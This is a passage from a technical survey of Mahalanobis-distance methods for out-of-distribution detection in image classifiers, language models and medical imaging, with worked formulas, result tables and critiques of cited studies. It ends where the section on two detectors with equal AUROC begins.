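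$$m\approx-\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

Janiak and colleagues used 50 neighbours and averaged the result over the dataset. With 50 neighbours, the formula gives 1.06 for points spaced evenly on a line and 2.12 for points spread evenly over a sheet, so it slightly overestimates the dimension.

The second number describes the shared covariance. Sort its eigenvalues from largest to smallest and fit a straight line to their logarithms:

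$$\log\lambda_j\approx a+s\,j$$

The slope $s$ is negative. If $|s|=0.005$, the variance halves every 139 directions. A steeper slope means that images of the same class differ mainly along a few directions.

The summary is the product $m|s|$. A local dimension of 20 and a slope of 0.005 would give 0.1, about the size of the values Janiak and colleagues plot. Across their networks, a lower product went with a lower FPR95, and their conference slides put the strength of the correlation at about 0.85. The local dimension and slope come from ID embeddings alone, so a developer could compute them before seeing any OOD images.

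The evidence for using the product as a pass-or-fail test of a network is weaker than the correlation suggests. The full results cover 22 networks, several of them close relatives, and the product was chosen after more than a dozen measures were compared on such networks, which tends to inflate its correlation. A fair check would apply the same product to networks from new families.

Janiak and colleagues' explanation is not entirely convincing either. They describe a trade-off in which embeddings with few local directions need compact classes, while embeddings with many give OOD inputs more ways to deviate. They read a steep slope as a sign of compact classes, so by this reasoning a steep slope should improve detection. But a steeper slope also raises the product, and higher products went with worse detection.

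Their second explanation fits the direction of the result better. Write $\delta$ for an embedding's deviation from the nearest class mean, and $p_j$ for the share of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ that lies in direction $j$. The Mahalanobis score is then a size multiplied by a stretch:

$$s(x)=\lVert\delta\rVert^2\,W,\qquad W=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{p_j}{\lambda_j}$$

In the two-class example, point $A$ has size 9 and stretch 0.25, so its score is $9 \times 0.25 = 2.25$. Point $B$ has size 2.25 and stretch 4, so its score is $2.25 \times 4 = 9$. When the eigenvalues are very unequal, the stretch can vary a lot among ID images, depending on the direction in which each one deviates. If this spreads out the ID scores, the threshold that accepts 95% of them rises and more OOD images pass.

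Janiak and colleagues tested how well geometry predicts the spread of the ID scores as they rescaled each network's embeddings. They combined the local dimension with the slope and curvature of the log eigenvalues, fitting the weights separately for each network. Even so, the rank correlation varied widely between networks, with a median of only 0.54. The mechanism is plausible, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

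### Adjusting the lengths by a chosen amount

If length is a problem for some networks and a useful signal for others, an obvious idea is to change it by a different amount for each. Janiak and colleagues replace each embedding $z$ with

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}$$

before fitting the means and covariance. The direction stays the same, and a length $r$ becomes $r/r^\beta=r^{1-\beta}$. For two embeddings of lengths $r_1$ and $r_2$, the ratio of the lengths becomes

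$$\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}\right)^{1-\beta}$$

As with Mahalanobis++, only such ratios matter. Here is the effect on two embeddings of lengths 10 and 30:

| $\beta$ | Length 10 becomes | Length 30 becomes | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100 | 900 | 9 |
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 5.48 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.316 | 0.183 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.33 |

Setting $\beta=0$ leaves the embeddings unchanged, and $\beta=1$ gives Mahalanobis++. Negative values exaggerate the differences in length. Above 1, the exponent $1-\beta$ is negative, so the order of lengths reverses and the longest embeddings become the shortest. Janiak and colleagues call this range a strong contraction, a term that omits the reversal. With $\beta=2$, images with originally long embeddings would pass too easily, instead of those with short embeddings as under the plain score.

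They tried values from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25. The value with the lowest FPR95 varied widely between networks and between OOD datasets, and was sometimes negative. Finding it takes OOD images, so they also proposed a rule that uses only held-out ImageNet training images:

1. For every $\beta$ on the grid, transform the embeddings and compute the product $P(\beta)=m(\beta)\,|s(\beta)|$.
2. Average the two values of $P$ at the ends of the grid.
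3. Choose the $\beta$ between the ends whose $P$ is farthest from that average.

If $P$ is 0.08 at one end of the curve and 0.10 at the other, the average of the two is 0.09. A peak of 0.13 in between is 0.04 from that average and a dip to 0.07 is 0.02 from it, so the rule picks the peak. If the curve has no clear turning point, the rule picks the $\beta$ with the largest $P$.

For most networks the curve has a peak, so the rule usually gives a high product. Yet across networks, a low product went with good detection. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation across networks need not determine the best $\beta$ within one. The two findings are compatible, because making one network's embeddings longer or shorter need not change whatever separates a BEiTv2 from a ViT. The strong correlation therefore lends little support to the rule, which must be judged by its results.

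The gains from choosing $\beta$ are modest. On the twelve fine-tuned networks, the average FPR95 was 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$, compared with 37.2% for the plain score and 36.0% after normalising. With the relative score, the chosen $\beta$ gave 35.8%, only 0.3 points better than normalising.

Most of the 0.7-point gain over normalising comes from the two ViTs that normalising had made about three points worse. For those two, the chosen $\beta$ brought FPR95 back to roughly the plain score's level. On the other ten networks the average gain was only 0.2 points. The rule is therefore mainly useful for avoiding normalisation where it does harm, though it can fail at that too. On a large EVA-02 outside this group, the chosen $\beta$ gave an FPR95 of 40.2%, worse than both the plain score (37.0%) and the normalised one (37.8%).

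### When the embedding has lost the difference

All of these adjustments work only if the embedding separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and sometimes it does not. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes feature collapse, in which a network maps OOD inputs into the same regions of the embedding space as ID inputs.

If an unfamiliar image $x$ and a familiar image $x'$ have the same embedding, then $s(\phi(x))=s(\phi(x'))$ for every score $s$, so no choice of covariance, normalisation or $\beta$ can separate them. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks* (2024) therefore calls detection impossible in principle where familiar and unfamiliar embeddings overlap.

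The cost is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a share $q$ of the OOD inputs have embeddings with exactly the same distribution as ID embeddings, and the rest are perfectly separate. The best score ranks the separate ones correctly every time and the collapsed ones correctly half the time, so the highest possible AUROC is

$$(1-q)+\frac q2=1-\frac q2$$

A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 95% of the collapsed OOD inputs, so FPR95 cannot fall below $0.95q$. With $q=30\%$, AUROC cannot exceed 85% and FPR95 cannot fall below 28.5%. These limits apply only to scores computed from this embedding. An earlier layer may still distinguish the collapsed inputs from ID inputs, which is one argument for using several layers, as Lee and colleagues did in 2018.

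Ordinary training does little to prevent feature collapse, because a classifier only has to separate its training classes. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares networks on a toy example with two classes of points shaped like interlocking half-moons. The networks have the same test accuracy, so one cannot tell from accuracy alone which of them has collapsed features. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects the problem to neural collapse, in which a network gives all images of a class nearly the same embedding and so retains little information about other differences between them.

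The usual remedy is to train the network under a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which bounds how much it can shrink or stretch distances:

$$K_L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert\le K_U\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

If $K_L$ is above zero, two different inputs cannot have the same embedding. In tests with a ResNet-18, *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that such constraints reduced collapse, mostly because of residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse.

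Preserving more information does not always improve detection. The same paper reports that forcing a digit classifier to encode colour made it worse at detecting some coloured OOD digits. Pixel distance between images is also a poor measure of novelty, because shifting a photograph of a dog slightly to the left changes most of its pixels but should not affect a detector's score.

A bad result on a trained network can come from the score or from the embedding. If another score works on the same embeddings, the first score was the problem. The contrastive ResNet-50 did very badly under the plain Mahalanobis score, but other scores showed that its embeddings held plenty of information. If every score tried fails, the cause is harder to identify. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark made from images in ImageNet's own validation set, tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers, and no combination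 had an FPR95 below 64.4%. The embeddings of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images may overlap, or all 21 detectors may miss the information that separates them.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Müller and Hein's table has ten pairs of networks with the same architecture and size, one trained only on the standard ImageNet and one first pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The plain score did better on the pretrained network in all ten pairs, and its FPR95 was 14.6 points lower on average. With normalised embeddings, the average difference was 14.9 points. Pretraining made about twice as much difference as normalising did. Bitterwolf and colleagues had likewise found their best detectors among networks pretrained only on ImageNet-21K.

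The kind of pretraining also matters. Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*, found that Mahalanobis scores did significantly worse on CLIP networks than on networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, even at similar accuracy. Their later results showed that this was largely a weakness of the score rather than of CLIP pretraining, since normalising lowered the FPR95 of the CLIP ViT-B from 43.2% to 28.1%, close to the 25.7% of ViT-B-augreg.

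Fine-tuning can even change which network looks best. Janiak and colleagues tested four versions of the base-size EVA-02, all pretrained in the same way:

| Fine-tuning | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, relative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet-21K | 56.5% | 36.7% |
| ImageNet | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 40.8% | 40.3% |

The version fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K is the worst of the four under the plain score and the best under the relative score. (The first network takes smaller images than the other three, so the comparison between the first row and the rest is not perfectly controlled.)

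Many researchers once thought that near-OOD detection needed fine-tuning. Fort and colleagues argued in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) that large Vision Transformers need supervised fine-tuning of all their weights to do it well. Ren and colleagues' results from the same year agreed, with fine-tuning raising the Mahalanobis AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 67% to 94%.

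Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, challenge this with newer networks. They left the pretrained weights unchanged and used no class labels. Their two detectors were the marginal Mahalanobis score and ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the ID embeddings and uses it to check whether the local shape of the density around a new embedding is typical. On DINOv3-L, a large successor to DINOv2, ReSCOPED reached 94.3% on the same CIFAR test, about as high as the fine-tuned network of 2021, so fine-tuning is no longer necessary for a good result on this test.

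Barkley and colleagues tested 59 combinations of networks and tasks and also found that the gap between their two detectors nearly disappeared in the strongest networks. They conclude that the choice of detector matters less as networks improve. Part of this effect could be due to a ceiling, because two AUROCs near 100% can't be far apart.

Müller and Hein's table gives the idea mixed support. On their most accurate network, an EVA-02 with 90.1% accuracy, the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores differ by only 6 points of FPR95. The two scores differ by 30 points on ViT-L-augreg, where the Mahalanobis score does almost as well as it does on the EVA-02.

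### Unknown to the classifier, familiar to the backbone

Pretraining can make it unclear what these tests measure. SSB-Hard takes its OOD classes from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K may have learned those classes, with labels, before fine-tuning. They still count as OOD because they are not among the standard thousand classes used to fine-tune the classifier.

*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) considers such overlap inevitable for CLIP when the test sets show common objects. It recommends testing on more specialised images, such as pathology slides and satellite photographs.

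Researchers do not check pretraining data for overlap with the test data, though they are stricter about overlap elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues, for example, left methods that train on OOD examples out of their ImageNet tests, partly because it is hard to find examples that do not overlap with the test data.

Does overlap explain why pretraining helps so much? If it did, one would expect the biggest improvement on SSB-Hard. The figures of Janiak and colleagues allow a rough test, with base-size networks trained on ImageNet alone or on ImageNet-21K first:

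| OOD dataset | ViT, FPR95 | DeiT3, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 84.3% → 75.9% | 82.9% → 78.0% |
| NINCO | 55.7% → 40.5% | 50.5% → 43.2% |
| iNaturalist | 20.6% → 5.8% | 18.3% → 8.1% |

The improvement was smaller on SSB-Hard than on the other two, so exposure to the test classes probably doesn't explain all of it. This is weak evidence, since ImageNet-21K may also contain classes from NINCO and iNaturalist, and SSB-Hard's classes are deliberately close to ImageNet's. Settling the question would require pretraining the same network twice, once without the test classes. Until then, a low FPR95 on a pretrained network is good evidence that it can flag classes outside its label list, but much weaker evidence that it can flag things absent from its training data.

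### What each kind of comparison can identify

Testing many scores on one network identifies the best score for that network on those datasets. The Mahalanobis score is far better than nearest neighbours on ViT-B-augreg but far worse on the contrastive ResNet-50, so correct measurements on each network alone would lead to opposite conclusions about which score is better.

Testing one score on many published networks shows how much its results vary, but usually not why, because the networks differ in architecture, data, training recipe and image size all at once. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) isolates the effect of the training recipe by keeping the architecture (ResNet-50) and training data (ImageNet) fixed. It compares 56 recipes using 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets.

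According to the summary by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, no detector was best for all 56 recipes. Average AUROC rose with accuracy from adversarially trained networks up to the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation, such as training on blended images. An earlier study, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022), also found that the most helpful recipe differs between detectors.

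Testing every score on every network also shows how scores and networks interact, but each score's average still depends on which networks are included. Over ViT-B-augreg and the contrastive ResNet-50 alone, the Mahalanobis score averages 60.6% and the nearest-neighbour score 50.7%, where lower is better. Over all 44 networks, the Mahalanobis score does better, with 42.5% against 48.9%. If the collection contained only networks like those two, the Mahalanobis score would have the better average as long as fewer than 37% of them resembled the ResNet.

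The average gain from normalising also depends on which networks are included, so different studies need not agree on it. Müller and Hein found an average gain of 7.6 points. Janiak and colleagues found 1.2 points, and 2.8 points on a wider set of 21 networks. The wider set includes the BEiTv2 fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, whose FPR95 fell from 43.6% to 29.8% with normalising.

Some of the disagreement may arise because papers that name the same network can get different embeddings from it. Both papers test a base-size ViT with augreg training, pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Müller and Hein report 84.5% accuracy and an FPR95 of 25.7% with the plain score, while Janiak and colleagues report 78.5% and 35.7%. The weights or the image preparation probably differed.

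Grids of results can also make a family of scores look more dependable than any one member. In the full results of *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, some Mahalanobis-type score is the best detector or within 2.3 points of the best on every network. But the best variant may differ between networks, and a developer without OOD images would have to pick one in advance.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to make that choice from ID data. They computed eight measures of neural collapse for VGG-13 networks and trained a simple model to predict which of 22 scores would be competitive. They then applied the model to ResNet-18 networks it had not seen, and it produced a shortlist of about eight scores for each network. They measured regret, the gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22. The shortlists' regret was 55% to 80% lower than that of the strongest single score.

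That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the best of eight scores has an advantage over any single score. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, which are a fairer baseline, the reduction was 36% for both near-OOD data and the middle group, and 65% for far-OOD data. This is still an improvement, but on 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned ViTs, random shortlists did about as well as the predicted ones. A developer would also still have to choose among the eight scores. So far, geometry predicts good detectors only between closely related convolutional networks.

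### Variation between training runs

Two training runs with the same recipe start from different random weights and end with different embeddings. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks per method for their smaller datasets, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used five random seeds for each of their main combinations of architecture and training method. On the full ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues, Müller and Hein, and Janiak and colleagues all used published networks without repeated runs.

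Comparing two scores on the same network removes some of this uncertainty, since both use identical embeddings, but it does not show that the better score would stay better after retraining. Between the two augreg ViTs, different fine-tuning alone changed the plain score's FPR95 by more than 28 points. A new random seed should matter less than a new fine-tuning recipe, but we can't tell how much less without repeated runs. The 0.7-point advantage of a chosen $\beta$ over plain normalisation is small enough that another set of training runs might erase it.

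## Results on text and medical images

The Mahalanobis score suits photographs of everyday objects because each image has one embedding, the training sets are large and labelled, and an unfamiliar input usually shows a new kind of object. Language models instead compute a vector for every token and often have no classes. Medical image datasets are small, and a hospital may want to flag images from a new scanner as much as images of a new disease.

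### From a sequence to one score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes one vector per token, called a hidden state. The developer has to choose a layer and reduce all its hidden states to a single number.

Mean pooling averages the hidden states $h_1,\dots,h_T$ into one vector $\bar h$, which the detector then scores. *AP-OOD* shows how this can fail, because very different sequences can have the same average. Suppose that $\mu=(0,0)$ and $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. A familiar sequence with tokens at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and an unfamiliar one with tokens at $(0,5)$ and $(0,-5)$ both average to $(0,0)$, so both score 0.

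The alternative is to score each token and then average the scores. With the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ throughout,

$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}(h_i-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(h_i-\mu)=(\bar h-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(\bar h-\mu)+\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}(h_i-\bar h)^T\Sigma^{-1}(h_i-\bar h)$$

The first term on the right is the mean-pooled score. The second measures the tokens' spread around their average, and mean pooling discards this spread. In the example, the average token score is 1 for the familiar sequence and 25 for the unfamiliar one.

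*AP-OOD* uses attention pooling, in which learned weights determine how much each token contributes. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), a failure detector for robots controlled by models that combine vision and language, measures a separate distance at each token position and keeps the largest. A maximum can detect a single unusual token that an average over a long sequence would dilute.

### Requests a chatbot does not handle

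Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, compared detectors on three datasets of chatbot requests. CLINC150 has the most classes, with 150 kinds of request. RoBERTa is a transformer pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned on the known requests, while the convolutional network (CNN) starts from fixed word vectors. The table gives AUROCs averaged over ten runs.

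| Dataset | CNN, softmax | CNN, Mahalanobis | RoBERTa, softmax | RoBERTa, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 94.1% | 95.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| ROSTD | 95.2% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| SNIPS | 93.7% | 87.1% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

On CLINC150, the Mahalanobis score on RoBERTa had an FPR95 of 7.3%, compared with 12.5% for the softmax baseline. But on SNIPS, the same score worsened detection with the CNN, so its performance depends on the network for text as it does for photographs.

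Small-variance directions were also important in the fine-tuned RoBERTa. Its class means were nearly perpendicular and about equally long, and each class's requests lay close to its mean. The CLINC150 embeddings therefore filled little more than 150 dimensions, and the out-of-distribution requests deviated mostly in the remaining ones. The marginal score, which ignores class labels, did about as well as the class-based score, as it had on house numbers. This pattern was absent from RoBERTa before fine-tuning and from the CNN.

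Most of the remaining errors were on OOD requests that resembled a known class. For example, the classifier had a class for sending text messages, and the detector wrongly accepted requests to read them. Some errors were labelling mistakes in the dataset, such as a request for today's weather forecast that was labelled OOD although the classifier had a weather class.

### Unfamiliar inputs and poor outputs

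In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) applied the relative score, which Ren had proposed a year earlier, to a summariser fine-tuned on BBC news articles and an English–French translator. They mean-pooled the final layer to get one embedding for the input text and another for the output text.

These tasks have no classes, so the team fitted a single Gaussian to the training texts. For the relative score, they fitted the background Gaussian to general web text, so the subtraction cancels whatever the training texts have in common with it. In the image version, both Gaussians came from the same training data.

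The usual measure of a language model's uncertainty is perplexity, which is high when the model assigns its own output a low probability per token. The table compares AUROCs for the summariser.

| OOD texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis, input | Relative, input | Mahalanobis, output | Relative, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 42.4% | 65.1% | 82.8% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| News from 38 publishers | 66.5% | 79.9% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
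| Chat dialogues | 85.1% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

The relative score helped most on the inputs closest to the training data, as in the CIFAR results. A logistic regression trained to tell BBC articles from web text did even better on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, reaching 99.7%.

The translator's results show that detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from predicting poor outputs. On legal texts, the input AUROC was 51.1% for the plain score and 38.9% for the relative score. These texts shared much of their vocabulary with the training data, and the model translated them well, so accepting them did little harm even though it counted as a detection error.

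Ren and colleagues therefore also tested selective generation, in which the system withholds outputs that are likely to be poor. People rated summaries from the BBC data and three other datasets on a scale of 1 to 5. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how closely a score's ranking of the summaries matches their ranking by rating, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relation.

| Score | $\tau$, BBC articles only | $\tau$, all four datasets |
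|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative, output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of both scores' percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Among BBC articles, the distance hardly predicted which summaries were good. It helped on the mixture of datasets largely because it separates them, and the summariser did worse on some than on others. For translation, perplexity remained the better single predictor even on mixed data, with a $\tau$ of 0.286 against 0.195 for the relative input score.

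### Errors in the answers of large language models

General-purpose language models train on very large text collections, most of them not public, so there is no obvious training distribution to fit. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) instead fitted the Gaussian to the hidden states of answers that had met a quality criterion. Their aim was to detect wrong answers rather than out-of-distribution inputs.

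The measure of success was the prediction rejection ratio, which is computed by rejecting answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and tracking the average quality of the rest. A random order gives 0 and a perfect order gives 1.

On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, distances computed from mean-pooled embeddings mostly scored around zero or below. Mean pooling's success in 2022 was on a different task, recognising unfamiliar inputs. Averaging token distances worked better on nearly every dataset, usually with hidden states from the middle layers rather than the last. Restricting the reference data to good answers raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets.

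The full method computes a relative distance at every layer and trains a linear regression to predict answer quality from these distances. Unlike the usual post-hoc detector, it needs examples of good and bad answers. The table gives the rejection ratios for Llama. In the last column, the regression was trained only on the other tasks.

| Test data | Answer probability alone | Distances alone | Distances and probability | Both, trained on other tasks |
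|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.681 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.598 |
| Medical questions (MedQUAD) | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 0.218 | 0.282 | 0.408 | 0.314 |

The distances helped a lot on some tasks and not at all on SciQ. On new tasks, the regression did worse than the answer probability alone for MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. A different way of combining the two signals roughly matched or beat the probability on all five tasks. The method added 5% to 8% to the running time, while methods that sample several answers added 315% or more.

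Vazhentsev and colleagues also looked for false claims in longer answers by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The distance-based score had an AUROC of 64.7%, a score based on claim probabilities had 71.6%, and the two combined had 75.0%. As with the summaries, the distance was more useful when added to the model's probabilities than when used in place of them.

*LPDS* (2026) uses a narrower reference set of correct answers, limited to the model's correct responses to variations of the same problem. It computes the Mahalanobis distance from the model's response on one variation to this set, using mean-pooled representations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The distance measures how unusual a response is for that problem, but an unusual response may still be correct.

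### The best layer depends on the anomaly

In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) tested the usual choice of computing the score from the last embedding. They used chest X-rays and computed the score after every operation in a ResNet-18.

In one study, researchers pasted grey squares or white rings onto held-out scans. The squares were easiest to detect in early layers and hard to detect in the last layer. The rings were easiest to detect at a different depth, and layer weights tuned for one shape worsened detection of the other.

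They then trained networks to recognise fluid around the lungs, using only scans without medical devices. In one test the OOD scans showed pacemakers. In the other, the network had trained on men and the OOD scans were of women. The AUROCs for the ResNet-18 were:

| Score | Pacemakers | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Mahalanobis, sum over all layers | 64.5% | 64.3% |
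| Mahalanobis, sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The best layer differed in each test, and finding it required OOD scans. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore suggest running several detectors at different depths and flagging a scan if any of them classifies it as OOD. With four detectors, the average of the ID and OOD accuracies was 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum of layers. The researchers tuned the four thresholds on the same two kinds of anomaly they tested on, so 71.4% is an upper bound on what a hospital could expect.

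### Three medical benchmarks

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors on a wider range of images. The MIDOG dataset contains microscope images of tumour tissue, PhaKIR contains video frames from gallbladder surgery, and OASIS-3 contains brain scans of healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease. The near-OOD sets include other cancers, other operations, and brains with strokes or tumours. The table shows near-OOD AUROCs for some of the detectors.

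| Detector | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| Residual (length within the small-variance directions) | 65.8% | 77.0% | 96.7% | 79.8% |
| Mahalanobis, last embedding | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 52.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% | 63.9% |
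| Softmax baseline | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% |

The multi-layer detector of 2018 performed best, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its results may be misleading. It learned its layer weights from validation images that included examples from the near-OOD datasets. It also seems to respond mainly to changes in equipment and staining, which show up in early layers. It almost perfectly separated tissue images that came from a different scanner, institution and species, but did much worse on images from the same scanner and institution that differed only in tumour type. A survey, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), describes the same weakness as common among Mahalanobis methods, which tend to detect changes of context well and changes of meaning poorly.

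The relative score, designed for near-OOD photographs, did almost 15 points worse than the plain score, probably because it uses only the directions in which the class means differ. There are at most two such directions for MIDOG's three classes and one for OASIS-3's two classes. A stroke is unlikely to show up along the one direction that separates healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's.

The softmax baseline did little better than guessing. In the surgery test, among frames that the classifier labelled as showing a grasper, the average top probability was 79% for frames from familiar operations and 94% for frames from robotic surgery on pigs.

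Gutbrod and colleagues found that embedding-based scores did better on medical images, while logit-based scores did better on ImageNet. They suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may make their embeddings more compact. They did not test this explanation, and one ImageNet comparison is not enough to confirm or reject it because results on photographs depend so much on the backbone.

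### Scoring what an autoencoder fails to reconstruct

*MaRS* applies the distance to a different vector. An autoencoder, a small network trained on ID embeddings, compresses each embedding $z$ to 128 numbers and tries to rebuild it as $\hat z$. The residual $r=z-\hat z$ is the part it failed to rebuild. The score is

$$s(x)=r^T\Sigma_r^{-1}r$$

where $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance of the residuals of ID images. The method needs no class labels. Its AUROCs on five medical test sets, using a small pretrained Vision Transformer, were:

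| Test | Length of the residual | Mahalanobis++ | MaRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG, new scanners | 86.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| MIDOG, near-OOD | 77.8% | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| MIDOG, far-OOD | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Chest X-rays, children against adults | 92.7% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Skin lesions, new types | 50.9% | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Average | 81.6% | 85.3% | 86.0% |

Replacing the plain length of the residual with a Mahalanobis distance gained 4.5 points, which is good evidence that the variance of each direction matters here too. The advantage over Mahalanobis++ is only 0.7 points. *MaRS* reports this advantage as statistically significant, but the test counted three training runs of the autoencoder as separate comparisons with a fixed baseline. The same test on the five averages in the table gives a p-value of about 0.31. On skin lesions, the only test of purely new classes, both methods perform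 close to chance.

Whether normalising helps depends on which embeddings the detector scores. The Vision Transformer ends with a layer that rescales each embedding, which is related to dividing the embedding by its length. Mahalanobis++ did better on embeddings taken after this layer, and *MaRS* did better on those taken before it.

*MaRS* split the MIDOG images the same way as Gutbrod and colleagues, so the backbones can be roughly compared. On near-OOD tissue, the nearest-neighbour score reached 61.6% with their classifier, which they had trained on the cell types, and 80.1% with the Vision Transformer, which had no training on tissue. The networks differ in other ways too, but the fine-tuning that helped with chatbot requests may have made detection harder here, because a classifier can sort cells without keeping much information about stains and scanners.

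## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order in which a detector ranks ID and OOD inputs, so we can use it to compare a detector whose Mahalanobis scores are in the thousands with one that uses softmax probabilities below one. But two detectors with the same AUROC can make very different mistakes at a given threshold.

### Building the ROC curve

At a given threshold, a detector flags some share of the OOD inputs (the detection rate) and some share of the ID inputs (the false-alarm rate). The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. In the earlier example, four ID images scored 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two OOD images scored 3.5 and 5:

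| Flag scores from | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3.5 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The curve starts at $(0,0)$ and moves up by 1/2 at each OOD image and right by 1/4 at each ID image. Each rightward step has a strip of width 1/4 below it, whose height is the share of OOD images that score higher than that ID image. The areas of the four strips add up to $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12+3\cdot\tfrac14\cdot1=\tfrac78$.

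The same argument works for any $m$ OOD scores $s_i$ and $n$ ID scores $t_j$ without ties:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\#\{i:s_i>t_j\}}{m}=\frac{\#\{(i,j):s_i>t_j\}}{mn}$$

The right-hand side is the share of OOD–ID pairs in which the OOD input scores higher, so the area equals a pairwise win rate. If the two inputs in a pair tie, the curve moves up and right at once. This diagonal segment cuts the pair's rectangle in half, so the tie counts as one half.

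### Rescaling the scores

If $g$ is a strictly increasing function, then $g(s_i)>g(t_j)$ exactly when $s_i>t_j$. Applying $g$ to every score therefore preserves the order of every pair, so the AUROC doesn't change. FPR95 doesn't change either, because $g$ transforms its threshold along with the scores.

A developer could compress the six scores above into the range from 0.50 to 0.51 without changing their order, and the AUROC would still be 87.5%. AUROC therefore does not measure calibration, for example whether about 80% of the inputs with a score of 0.8 are OOD. It also does not help anyone choose a threshold.

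The function has to be the same for every input. Dividing embeddings by their length or subtracting the marginal score changes the scores of some inputs more than others, so these steps can change the AUROC.

AUROC also hardly ranks working detectors when the OOD data are easy to detect, because they all score close to the maximum of 100%, though such a test can still reveal a broken detector. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) lists eight detectors for CIFAR-10 networks, and all eight have an AUROC between 99.96% and 100% when the OOD data are handwritten digits.

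### Two detectors with an AUROC of 90%

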